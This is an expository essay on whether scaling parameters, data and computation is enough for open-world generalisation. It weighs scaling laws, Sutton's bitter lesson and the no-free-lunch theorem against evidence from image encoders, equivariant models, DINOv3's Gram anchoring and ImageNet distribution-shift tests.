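# Is scale enough for open-world generalisation, or are better architectures and inductive biases also needed?

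## The question, its terms and the two main arguments

A machine-learning system generalises when it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. Open-world generalisation is the ability to do this in settings whose objects, scenes, tasks and events nobody can list in advance. A robot arm in a factory cell does not need it. The arm lifts the same part from the same tray under the same lamp, so its engineers can list nearly everything that might go wrong, and a few thousand recorded lifts are enough to train it. In an unfamiliar kitchen, they cannot list everything the arm might encounter. The mug may be clear glass that the camera can barely detect, the drawer may stick, or somebody may have left a phone in the sink.

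Machine-learning systems improve predictably as developers increase their scale, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training data and the computation spent on training. Researchers disagree about whether more scale is enough for open-world generalisation, or whether it also requires better architectures (the layout of a model's computations), better prior assumptions and better forms of supervision. The question can be answered only if "scale alone" is defined strictly, as increasing parameters, data and computation while keeping the architecture, the training objective and the kind of supervision fixed.

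Training examples come from some mix of situations, called a distribution. A test is in distribution when it draws on the same mix, and out of distribution when it differs from the training data in some respect that matters to the task. For example, a kitchen at night is out of distribution for a robot trained only on daytime recordings. Much of what is new to a robot in a kitchen is a new combination of familiar elements. Fifty objects, twenty containers, ten actions and thirty rooms make 110 elements and 300,000 combinations, and a robot may have met every element but only one combination in a hundred. Combinatorial generalisation is the ability to handle the combinations it has not met. Zero-shot performance is performance on a task or setting without any training examples of it.

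### Inductive bias, built in and learned

If inputs of 4, 8 and 11 give outputs of 4, 8 and 11, most people predict that an input of 0 will give 0, because the line y = x fits all three measurements. The curve y = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits them, since the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, but it gives −352 at 0. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) use these two functions to show that the measurements don't determine which function is correct. Their version uses arithmetic that wraps round at 19, so the curve gives 9 at 0.

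A learner's inductive bias is its preference for one generalisation over another that fits the training data equally well, such as the line over the curve. Repeating the same three measurements a million times would not distinguish between the two functions, but one measurement at 6 would, because the line gives 6 there and the curve gives 26.

Designers can build a bias into the architecture. A convolutional network, the standard image model of the 2010s, slides the same small filters over every part of a picture, so if it recognises a pattern in one corner, it also recognises it in another. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers, Rezaee (2026) similarly describes networks for sets, which ignore the order of the elements because a set has none.

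A model can also acquire its bias in earlier training, in which case the bias is called a learned prior. Rezaee's example is TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. Its bias comes mainly from pretraining on a huge range of synthetic prediction tasks, and with light adaptation the same prior works for forecasting time series. Learned priors make the dispute less clear-cut. A robot model that starts from a network trained on web images gets some of its bias from that data, so supporters of scale can credit the bias to scale. Sceptics can answer that people still had to choose what the network learned first and from which data.

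That decision is part of the supervision structure, which covers what a model learns to predict, from which inputs and labels, and in what order the training stages come. One such choice is to train a world model, which represents the state of an environment and predicts how it will change. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a world model as one that takes the current state and an action, and returns probabilities for the next state, the next observation and the reward.

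### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its scale. Its usual form is

error = floor + A × N^(−α)

where N is whatever grows: parameters, examples or computation. The floor is the error that remains however large N becomes, for instance because nobody could predict the next word of a sentence with certainty. The rest is the reducible error. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted this form to models of images, video, captioned pictures and mathematical problems, all with one architecture, the transformer, which also underlies most language models. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave parameters and data a term each: loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where loss is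 the prediction error that training reduces, E is the floor and D is the amount of data.

Suppose the error floor is 2% and a model trained on one million examples has a 10% error rate, so that 8 points are reducible. If α is 0.5, four million examples halve those 8 points and the error drops to 6%. If α is 0.1, four million examples only bring it down to about 9%. Each halving of the reducible error takes 2^(1/α) times as many examples, which is 1,024 times as many when α is 0.1. The model would then need about a billion examples to reach 6% and about 10^15 to reach 3%.

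Measured exponents are often that small. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) collected several in *Beyond neural scaling laws* and judged such improvement unsustainable, because cutting error from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data.

| What grows | Exponent | Growth that halves the reducible error | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, machine translation | 0.35 to 0.48 | 4 to 7 times | Sorscher and colleagues |
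| Parameters, video | 0.24 | 18 times | Henighan and colleagues |
| Parameters, images of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | about 200 times | Henighan and colleagues |
| Examples, language | 0.095 | about 1,500 times | Sorscher and colleagues |
| Parameters, language | 0.070 | about 20,000 times | Henighan and colleagues |

The two language rows overstate the difficulty somewhat. Their fits have no term for irreducible error, so they count the error on unpredictable words as reducible. A small drop in loss can also bring a large gain on particular tasks, as Sorscher and colleagues note.

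A small exponent also makes design changes valuable. If a better architecture lowers A by 20% and leaves α unchanged at 0.1, it helps as much as training on about nine times as much data. If the architecture raises α, its advantage grows with scale.

Sorscher and colleagues also made the error of image classifiers fall faster than a power law, by choosing which images to train on. They ranked the images by difficulty, kept only the most informative ones, and discarded a larger share as the pool grew. This requires a good ranking, though, and most of the ten ranking methods they tried did poorly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

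A scaling law describes error on data like the training data. Researchers can fit the same formula to error on a shifted test set, and *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) does so for models of heart recordings, both in and out of distribution. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) therefore overstates the limit when it claims that scaling laws carry no information about shifted data. But researchers need the shifted test set first, because the in-distribution curve does not give them the out-of-distribution one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that even for the in-distribution curve, the exponents are not universal and the power-law form may be an artefact of the fitting.

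Henighan and colleagues tested models trained on mathematics problems on harder problems than those in training. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only to the extent that they did better on the training distribution, so size gave no extra help with extrapolation.

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on eight real prediction tasks, including flight delays and bank fraud, with 10,000 to about ten million examples. They tested the models on in-distribution data and on shifted data, which mostly came from a later period than the training data. More training data usually improved both scores. On several tasks, however, when simple neural networks were tuned on in-distribution data, adding examples beyond about a million improved the in-distribution score but worsened the shifted one. Tuning on data that resembled the shifted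 test generally prevented the decline. Better architectures and training procedures also helped at every data size.

### The case for scale

The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. Sutton argues that over seventy years of research, general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Chess researchers encoded human understanding of the game, but massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Search and self-play succeeded in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks that build in little more than convolution replaced hand-designed features.

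Sutton explains the pattern by the falling price of computation. He argues that building in human knowledge helps within a single research project, but over longer periods far more computation becomes available and the methods that can use it work better. Built-in knowledge reaches a plateau and may even obstruct progress. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover things. He would leave out ideas such as space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, which are the ones that advocates of structured models for robots want to build in.

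Sutton's argument leaves room for new methods as well as scale. Deep search, self-play and the neural networks that replaced hand-made features were all changes of method. He claims that the changes that last are those that improve with computation, which is compatible with the view that the kitchen robot still needs a new learning method of that kind. Developments in vision since 2019 have mostly supported him, since, as Ebtekar and colleagues note, architectures with weaker built-in structure have largely replaced convolution.

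The essayist Gwern made a bolder claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor. Although its developers trained it only to predict the next piece of text, it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, an ability that nobody had designed into it. Gwern's claim, which he calls the strong scaling hypothesis, is that once a field finds one architecture that scales well, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on sufficiently varied data.

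He also proposes a mechanism. A network can memorise thousands of sums more easily than it can encode the rule for addition. It cannot memorise all the sums on the internet, so with enough data the rule becomes the easier solution and training settles on it. The same reasoning explains why he values the last small improvements in loss. Always matching "she" to a woman's name, rather than guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. That barely changes the average, though any reader would notice the difference. Getting causality, common sense and long arguments right lowers the loss by even less.

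*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a result that Sutton would expect. A reasoning model with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward to format its answers properly and check its own work. A model with one trillion parameters learned to do both through reinforcement learning without that reward. Scale replaced a piece of supervision in this case, but two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

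Making a model larger without giving it more data can reduce generalisation. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) examines property induction in language models, which means extending a fact about one category to related categories. Models with more pretraining did this more reliably, but at a fixed data budget larger models generalised less, perhaps because they had more room to memorise. This fits Gwern's mechanism rather well, in which a network with few examples can easily memorise them and has no pressure to learn the rule.

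### Why scale may be necessary but not sufficient

Most critics of scale alone accept that scale helps. They doubt that it is enough, and they have three separate reasons.

One argument is that training data never cover every rare situation. Suppose a kitchen can produce 100,000 kinds of odd event, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any given hour. An odd event would then occur about every ten hours, yet a million hours of recordings would miss about 37% of the kinds. Ten times as many recordings would catch nearly all 100,000 kinds, but a real kitchen also has rarer ones.

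In *From Word to World* (2025), language models learn to predict how text-based environments respond to actions. Their accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 recorded runs in three rule-bound environments and at around 70,000 in a simulated web shop, but it was still rising at 160,000 on a benchmark of varied software tools. Those who think scale is enough can cite that continued rise, while those who think better architectures are also needed can reply that nobody knows how much more data the models would need.

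Gwern answers the coverage argument by saying that a model that solves the long tail must have learned to generalise, because memorisation could not have solved it. That is true, but it does not show that a given model will solve the long tail with the data available. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that agents need a wider range of environments with different rules, and that more runs or tasks inside the same benchmarks are no substitute.

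A deeper worry is that several rules can fit the same observations, as the line and the curve did. If the rules agree on every training example, more examples of that kind won't help the learner choose between them, and its inductive bias will determine its predictions where the rules disagree.

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to copy sequences of two to ten symbols. Copying is about the simplest rule there is, yet a standard transformer failed completely on longer sequences. An existing alternative way of encoding position helped. The team then replaced fixed mathematical functions inside the network with curves optimised on sequences of up to 15 symbols, which further raised accuracy on longer sequences but did not fully solve the problem. So the architecture's bias was part of the obstacle. However, few of the benefits carried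 over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the improved designs did worse than the standard transformer. Similar optimisation for ordinary language and code brought only small gains.

Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta and now head of a company that develops world models, suggests that people can often act well in situations they have never met because they learn internal models of how the world works. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* summarises his argument. It gives a reason to want AI systems that learn such models, but it does not show that a large enough ordinary network would fail to learn them.

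The remaining reason is that scaling might work in principle but need more data than anyone can collect. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of usable text in the world, about a thousand times the roughly 300 billion in GPT-3's training data. If the language exponent of 0.095 held over that range, training on all the text would roughly halve the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues projected in 2022 that a model with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, most of the world's supply. No comparable supply of data exists for training robots.

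The cost argument is the most vulnerable to new developments, because it depends on prices and scaling exponents that can change. Selecting better examples and learning a prior from cheaper data both lower the cost. But both also change what the model learns from, so a success that relied on them would not show that scale alone is enough.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem settles

People who favour specialised design often cite the no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with a person who guesses on each of three mornings whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls were. Each bowl is either tasty or not, so there are eight possible histories. Any rule for guessing gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three, and none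 right in the last, so every rule is right half the time on average across the eight.

The general proof also uses counting. In Ebtekar and colleagues' example, with 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs, about 288 quintillion functions agree with the three measurements, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers at 0. A learner beats chance on unseen inputs only if some functions are likelier than others and its bias favours the likelier ones.

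The no free lunch theorem does not show that every domain needs a tailor-made architecture, because its averages treat all conceivable problems as equally likely. David Wolpert, who proved the original version, uses that assumption as a tool for proofs and does not recommend it (*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, 2020). In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues point out that nearly all of those problems are patternless, whereas real data share a great deal of simple structure. They rearranged tables of clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks were still biased towards the correct labels over random ones. Evidently, one flexible learner with a bias towards simple functions can serve many domains.

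Such a learner may still not work well in the kitchen. Wolpert adds that the unequal likelihood of real problems does not by itself show which algorithm suits them. Performance depends on how well an algorithm's bias matches the problems it meets. A huge transformer has a bias, and its learned priors depend on an earlier one, because past problems alone never determine what the next will be like. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the same counting argument to a sequence of learning problems. The theorem therefore shows that some bias is necessary, but not which one, whether designers have to build it in, or whether scaled-up general models already have it.

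### How to tell what produced a gain

Only experiments can answer this question, and how much an experiment can contribute depends on what the researchers scaled, what else they changed, and whether they compared the alternatives at equal data or equal computation.

Hoffmann and colleagues set a good example when they compared their language model Chinchilla with the older Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters (70 billion against 280 billion), about four times its training data, and the same total computation. It scored 67.6% on a broad test of academic knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0%. The team also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the tokeniser (which cuts text into fragments) and the mix of text, and listed these differences. Because computation was equal, the gain came mostly from a better split between parameters and data, and readers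 can see what might account for the rest.

Many comparisons are less careful. *Drift Happens* (2026) measures how different architectures decay as their test data age, but the architectures differ in size as well as in bias. On one dataset, the smallest versions of three architectures held up better than the larger ones. Such results can't show how much of the difference is due to design. Removing a component is often more informative. Rezaee describes a study that removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. The resulting versions were orders of magnitude smaller and matched or beat the originals.

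Comparing designs at a single scale is rarely enough, because Sutton predicts that built-in structure will help at first and stop helping later. An advantage that persists as the data grow tenfold and a hundredfold, like the one Rubachev and colleagues found for better designs on tables, is stronger evidence than a large advantage on a small dataset. The better design can also depend on whether the comparison holds data or computation equal. Teney and colleagues' optimised transformers learned language slightly better than standard ones from the same text, but their components run less efficiently, so the standard transformer remains the better choice for anyone paying for the computation.

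## Image encoders: built-in structure against more training images

An image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, called features, which other software uses to name an object, trace its outline or guide a gripper towards it. The value of built-in structure depends heavily on whether researchers compare encoders at equal data or at equal computation.

The small sliding filters of a convolutional network build in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The vision transformer drops most of this built-in structure. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so that a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches, and fed them to an ordinary transformer like words in a sentence. In every layer, attention updates each patch with a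 learned weighted average of all the patches, near or far. An extra entry, the class token, collects information from the patches in the same way, and the classifier uses only that entry. Each patch also carries a learned position marker, but at the start of training the markers contain no information about which patches are neighbours. If the patches of every picture were scrambled in the same way, a vision transformer would learn about as well as before, while a convolutional network would lose much of its advantage.

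With enough data, the transformer learned some of the missing structure. Neighbouring patches developed similar position markers, and part of the attention in the early layers concentrated on nearby patches, much as a convolution does.

### Where transformers overtook convolutional networks

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on three sets of labelled photographs: ImageNet with 1.3 million, a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million, and Google's private JFT collection with 303 million. When trained on the smallest set, the transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets (the standard convolutional networks) of comparable size, and the large transformer did worse than the smaller one. At 14 million images the two transformers were about level, and the large one showed its full benefit only at 303 million.

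"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" trained transformers and ResNets on random subsets of JFT, with the same settings throughout, to find how much data transformers need to overtake ResNets. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that needed similar computation on 9 million images, and better on 90 million or more. The paper concludes that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". The experiment comes close to testing scale alone in the strict sense, because the architecture and the kind of supervision stayed fixed while the data grew. The ResNets also needed two to four times as much computation as the transformers to reach the same accuracy.

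Two months later, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, reached similar accuracy without the 300 million images. They trained an 86-million-parameter transformer from the earlier study on ImageNet alone and raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 83.1% at the same image resolution. They relied on heavy augmentation, training on altered copies of the images. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle of one image into another. Without these two techniques, accuracy at the lower training resolution fell from 81.8% to 75.8%.

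Touvron and colleagues then added distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's answers as well as the true labels. A convolutional teacher with 80.0% accuracy produced a better student (82.7%) than a transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy did (81.9%). They think the student probably inherited the teacher's convolutional bias, though they admit that this is hard to prove. The distilled transformer did disagree with the convolutional teacher on fewer images (10%) than an undistilled one did (13%). With longer training and higher resolution, the distilled model reached 85.2%, compared with 84.15% for a transformer of the same size trained on JFT.

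Neither augmentation nor distillation counts as scale. Augmentation encodes a designer's knowledge that a tilted or recoloured cat is still a cat, and distillation changes the supervision. The training recipe restored the bias that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had removed from the architecture. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) shows this more directly with a small transformer and just 50,000 to 100,000 training images. Attention became local only when the recipe included CutMix.

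Another weakness of the claim that transformers scale better is that the early comparisons used rather old convolutional networks. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) showed that a modernised convolutional design could compete with leading transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained NFNets, a purely convolutional family, on about four billion labelled images. Their largest run used 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips and reached 90.3% on ImageNet after further training on that dataset, or 90.4% with extra augmentation. The team estimated that two transformers that had scored 90.2% and 90.3% would have needed 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours on the same chips.

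| Encoder | Type | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 1.3 million | 76.5% | Touvron and colleagues |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 14 million | 85.3% | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 303 million | 87.8% | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| BiT-L | convolutional | 303 million | 87.5% | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| DeiT-B, distilled | transformer | 1.3 million | 85.2% | Touvron and colleagues |
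| NFNet-F5 | convolutional | 1.3 million | 86.8% | Smith and colleagues |
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | about 4 billion | 90.4% | Smith and colleagues |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | about 3 billion | 90.2% | Smith and colleagues |

The models in the table differ in size and image resolution, so small gaps between rows mean little. The NFNets also run better on that chip than on others. Still, the near-tie at billions of images makes a large advantage for either design unlikely. Smith and colleagues conclude that computation and data matter most for any sensibly designed model, and take this as support for Sutton's bitter lesson. The result fits only part of Sutton's essay, though, because the built-in structure did not obstruct progress even at four billion images.

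More recent work supports the view that structure matters most when data are scarce. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) adds a bias towards spatial neighbours to vision transformers. The bias gave larger models only marginal gains when they trained on all of ImageNet, but it substantially helped large pretrained models adapt to a task with little data. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compares encoders by how closely their internal responses match those of the brain's visual areas. Architectures differed clearly on this measure after training on few images, but converged with more training. All of this work concerns familiar kinds of images, so it does not show how well encoders such as CLIP, which learns from captioned images, handle unfamiliar ones.

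### Symmetry at equal data and at equal computation

The convolutional assumption about position is one example of a general property. A network f is equivariant to a set of transformations if applying any one of them, g, to the input changes the output in the same way:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

For a convolution, g is a shift, so if a cup moves ten pixels to the right, the network's response to it moves too. Physical scenes have other symmetries as well. For example, turning a whole scene by 90 degrees, including the direction of gravity, turns everything that happens in it by 90 degrees. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested whether building in such a symmetry still helps when data and computation are plentiful.

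The task was to predict the motion of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide in a simulator. The network received the objects' shapes and their positions at two moments, and predicted their positions at the next moment. The two models compared were a standard transformer and a transformer built to be equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections.

At a fixed computation budget, the equivariant model did much better than the standard transformer when there were few distinct training examples. With data augmentation, which rotated, shifted and reflected each scene afresh every time it was used, the standard transformer became as data-efficient as the equivariant model over thousands of passes through the data.

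Augmentation did not help when the supply of examples was effectively unlimited and the models had equal computation. Here the equivariant model's error was about half the standard model's at every budget from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. The fitted scaling laws, with C for computation, were:

standard: error = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

On the first curve, halving the error takes about 13 times as much computation, so the symmetry helped considerably. The exponents imply that the standard transformer would catch up at around 10^27 operations, but their uncertainty ranges overlap and the extrapolation spans eight orders of magnitude, so this estimate is not very reliable. The more serious problem is that the team counted idealised operations. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant model had less efficient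 code, which could cancel most of its advantage in practice. Developers of a well-known protein-folding model chose augmentation over equivariance.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports a stronger result for models that predict the forces between atoms. The scaling exponent depended on the architecture, so models with more built-in symmetry had a lead that grew with scale. This bias may hold up better than convolution because it is exactly true. The laws of motion do not change when a scene rotates, whereas in a photograph a patch's position carries information (the sky is usually at the top) and distant patches are often related.

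### DINOv3: patch features that got worse with training

The image models described so far mostly learned from labels. Meta's DINO encoders learn without them, so their developers can use far more pictures. Training uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The student receives several large and small crops of a picture, the teacher receives only the large ones, and the student learns to match the teacher's summary of the picture. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. A second objective, iBOT, hides some patches from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's features for them.

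According to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, the first DINO had 80 million parameters and one million training images, and DINOv2 had about a billion parameters and 142 million images. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled up to 6.7 billion parameters and a main dataset of 1.7 billion images, which they selected from a pool of about 17 billion on Instagram. After the same number of training steps, a model trained on the raw pool scored 70.1% on a species-recognition test, while one trained on the final mixture, which also included standard research datasets, scored 87.0%.

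Over a million training steps, accuracy at classifying whole images kept rising. Segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, got worse after about 200,000 steps, and in the largest model it fell below its early level. The team had seen a milder form of this decline in DINOv2. The decline affects long training runs of models with more than about 300 million parameters.

To diagnose the problem, Siméoni and colleagues measured how similar one patch's features were to those of every other patch. At 200,000 training steps, the similar patches formed a clear, compact region. By 600,000 steps, many irrelevant patches also looked similar. The patch features had also become more like the class token, so each patch increasingly described the whole image and lost information about its own location. Such features would be of little use to a robot reaching for a mug, which needs to tell the handle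 from the counter behind it.

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, adds a term to the training objective:

loss = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S holds the student's features for one patch, scaled to length one. The product X_S X_Sᵀ is a table of the similarity between every pair of patches, with 65,536 entries for a picture of 256 patches. X_G holds the corresponding features from the Gram teacher, a copy of the network saved early in training, before the damage. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. Suppose the similarity between a mug patch and a counter patch was 0.1 in the early copy and has risen to 0.6. That pair adds (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25 to the loss each time it appears in the table. The features can still change as long as the similarities stay close to the old ones, so the network can keep improving at recognition.

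The team switched this term on only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. On ADE20k, a segmentation test scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions, the model's score rose from 50.3 to 53.6, and to 55.7 when the Gram teacher processed the images at double resolution. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%. A Gram teacher saved at a million steps worked poorly because its patch features had already deteriorated.

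DINOv2 scored 49.5 on ADE20k. Six times the parameters and twelve times the images appear to have added less than one point to that score, and Gram anchoring then added more than five. This assumes that the two sets of results come from comparable evaluations, which their nearly identical final scores of 55.7 and 55.9 suggest. Web-DINO, another group's attempt to scale the DINOv2 method to seven billion parameters without selecting the images, scored only 42.7. Convolution became less important as the data grew, but the weakness in this objective appeared only because the models and training runs had grown, and better supervision was necessary to get the benefit of scale.

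Sutton might also accept this change. Gram anchoring contains no labels and no rule about what pictures look like, since its target comes from the network's own earlier state. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue developed outside Meta, uses it in a second training stage with a copy of the network saved at 200,000 steps.

### Competing explanations of the damage

Researchers still disagree about why the patch features deteriorate. *CODI* (2026) attributes it to the class token, which draws mainly on a few informative patches, such as a cat's eyes and mouth, while the errors fall mostly on patches it neglects, such as the wheels of a bus. *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) attributes it to attention that lets general information spread too freely between patches, and makes the attention more selective from the start.

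Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, tested whether size alone solves the problem. They trained four sizes of transformer on ImageNet with and without iBOT. iBOT improved classification and segmentation at every size. In the two smaller models, however, it cut accuracy at matching patches between a crop and the full picture by 12 and 17 percentage points. In the two larger models, it raised that accuracy by 3 to 4 points but made colour and texture harder to recover from the final layer.

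Gram anchoring was also only a partial fix when Weng and colleagues tried it on two models. In the smaller one, patch matching rose from 24.8% to 30.1%, and to 40.8% when the Gram teacher came from a model trained without iBOT. In the larger one, neither version consistently improved matching, though the second recovered some of the lost colour and texture. Weng and colleagues suggest that anchoring preserves whatever the Gram teacher does well. Their models trained on about a thousandth as many images as DINOv3, so the pattern may differ at DINOv3's scale.

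*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about the cause. It found that information about the whole picture leaks from the class token back into the patches through attention. Blocking that path in already trained models improved object discovery and segmentation without new data. If the leak is the main cause, a small change to the architecture might partly replace Gram anchoring. Training a model of DINOv3's size with the path blocked from the start would test that.

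## Recognising images unlike the training set

Most of the ImageNet scores above come from test photographs that the dataset's creators collected in the same way as the training photographs. Several later tests keep ImageNet's categories but change the pictures.

ImageNetV2 departs least from the original ImageNet images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could, using photographs from the same website and period. Nearly every classifier lost 11 to 14 percentage points on the 10,000 new images, and the best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models barely changed, and the more accurate models lost slightly less, which is the opposite of what would be expected if years of tuning had overfitted them to the original test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new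 images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels. The drop may also be partly an artefact of the selection, since *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that only 3.6 points remain after correcting for statistical biases.

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had online workers photograph objects in their own homes, with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Networks trained on ImageNet did 40 to 45% worse on these pictures than on ImageNet. Chairs in ImageNet tend to be upright and in the kind of room where chairs are found, so a network can score well partly by recognising the room.

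The other two tests change the style of the images. ImageNet-R, built by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, misclassified 7.9% of the ordinary photographs in those categories and 63.9% of the renditions. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 categories. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, recognised only 12% of them. It mistook an Afghan hound for a mop and a stethoscope for a hook, probably because it relied on local details such as fur and curved outlines.

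A rule based on fur texture and a rule based on body shape fit the same data, so training a network on more photographs of Afghan hounds does little to make it rely on shape.

### Effective robustness

A network that improves on ordinary photographs usually improves on unusual ones too. A higher score on a shifted test therefore does not show that a method has made the network more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two effects by defining effective robustness as the accuracy on the shifted test above what accuracy on the standard test predicts:

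effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

Here β is the trend among ordinary ImageNet models. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits well:

predicted accuracy = 1.11 × standard accuracy − 20.2

OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from captioned web images, makes a good example. According to Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, it scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4%, so CLIP's effective robustness was about 5.7 points. An ordinary ImageNet model would have needed about 81.4% on the standard test to do as well on the shifted one. (Taori and colleagues fitted their trend on a transformed scale, which gives slightly different numbers.)

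Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 86 designed or trained to be robust. Different architectures did not improve effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what standard accuracy predicts, and most robustness methods did little on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but the gains were small and inconsistent. One network trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while another, trained on JFT's 300 million images, gained none.

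Taori and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, down to a thirty-second of its size. Using larger subsets raised accuracy but not effective robustness. This is close to a test of scale alone, though they caution that effective robustness might improve only with datasets larger than ImageNet.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that robustness methods can help. On ImageNet-R, ten times as much labelled data cut ResNet-50's error only from 63.9% to 62.8%, and a larger network cut it to 58.7%. Two augmentation methods that heavily distort the training images together cut it to 53.2%, probably because they make the network rely less on texture. But no augmentation method they tried helped much when a classifier trained on North American shopfronts had to classify French ones, and the error rate roughly doubled with every method.

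### Why CLIP was more robust

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. During training, a contrastive objective makes each image's features similar to those of its own caption and unlike those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with one phrase per category, such as "a photo of a teapot", and picks the closest. It can therefore classify ImageNet images zero-shot, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples.

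Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with EfficientNet-L2, a leading ImageNet model also trained on JFT images. They also tested CLIP with a simple classifier fitted to its features using ImageNet's labels.

| Test | EfficientNet-L2 | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP with ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.3% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.2% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 74.7% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
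| ObjectNet | 68.5% | 72.3% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 47.6% | 60.2% | 57.4% |

Zero-shot CLIP was 12 points behind on ImageNet but ahead on three of the four shifted tests. Fitting the classifier recovered most of the 12 points but made CLIP worse on those three tests. On ObjectNet, 2.3 points of the difference come from giving zero-shot CLIP the test's own category names. These 2021 scores no longer represent the best models, but the argument they started about the cause still matters.

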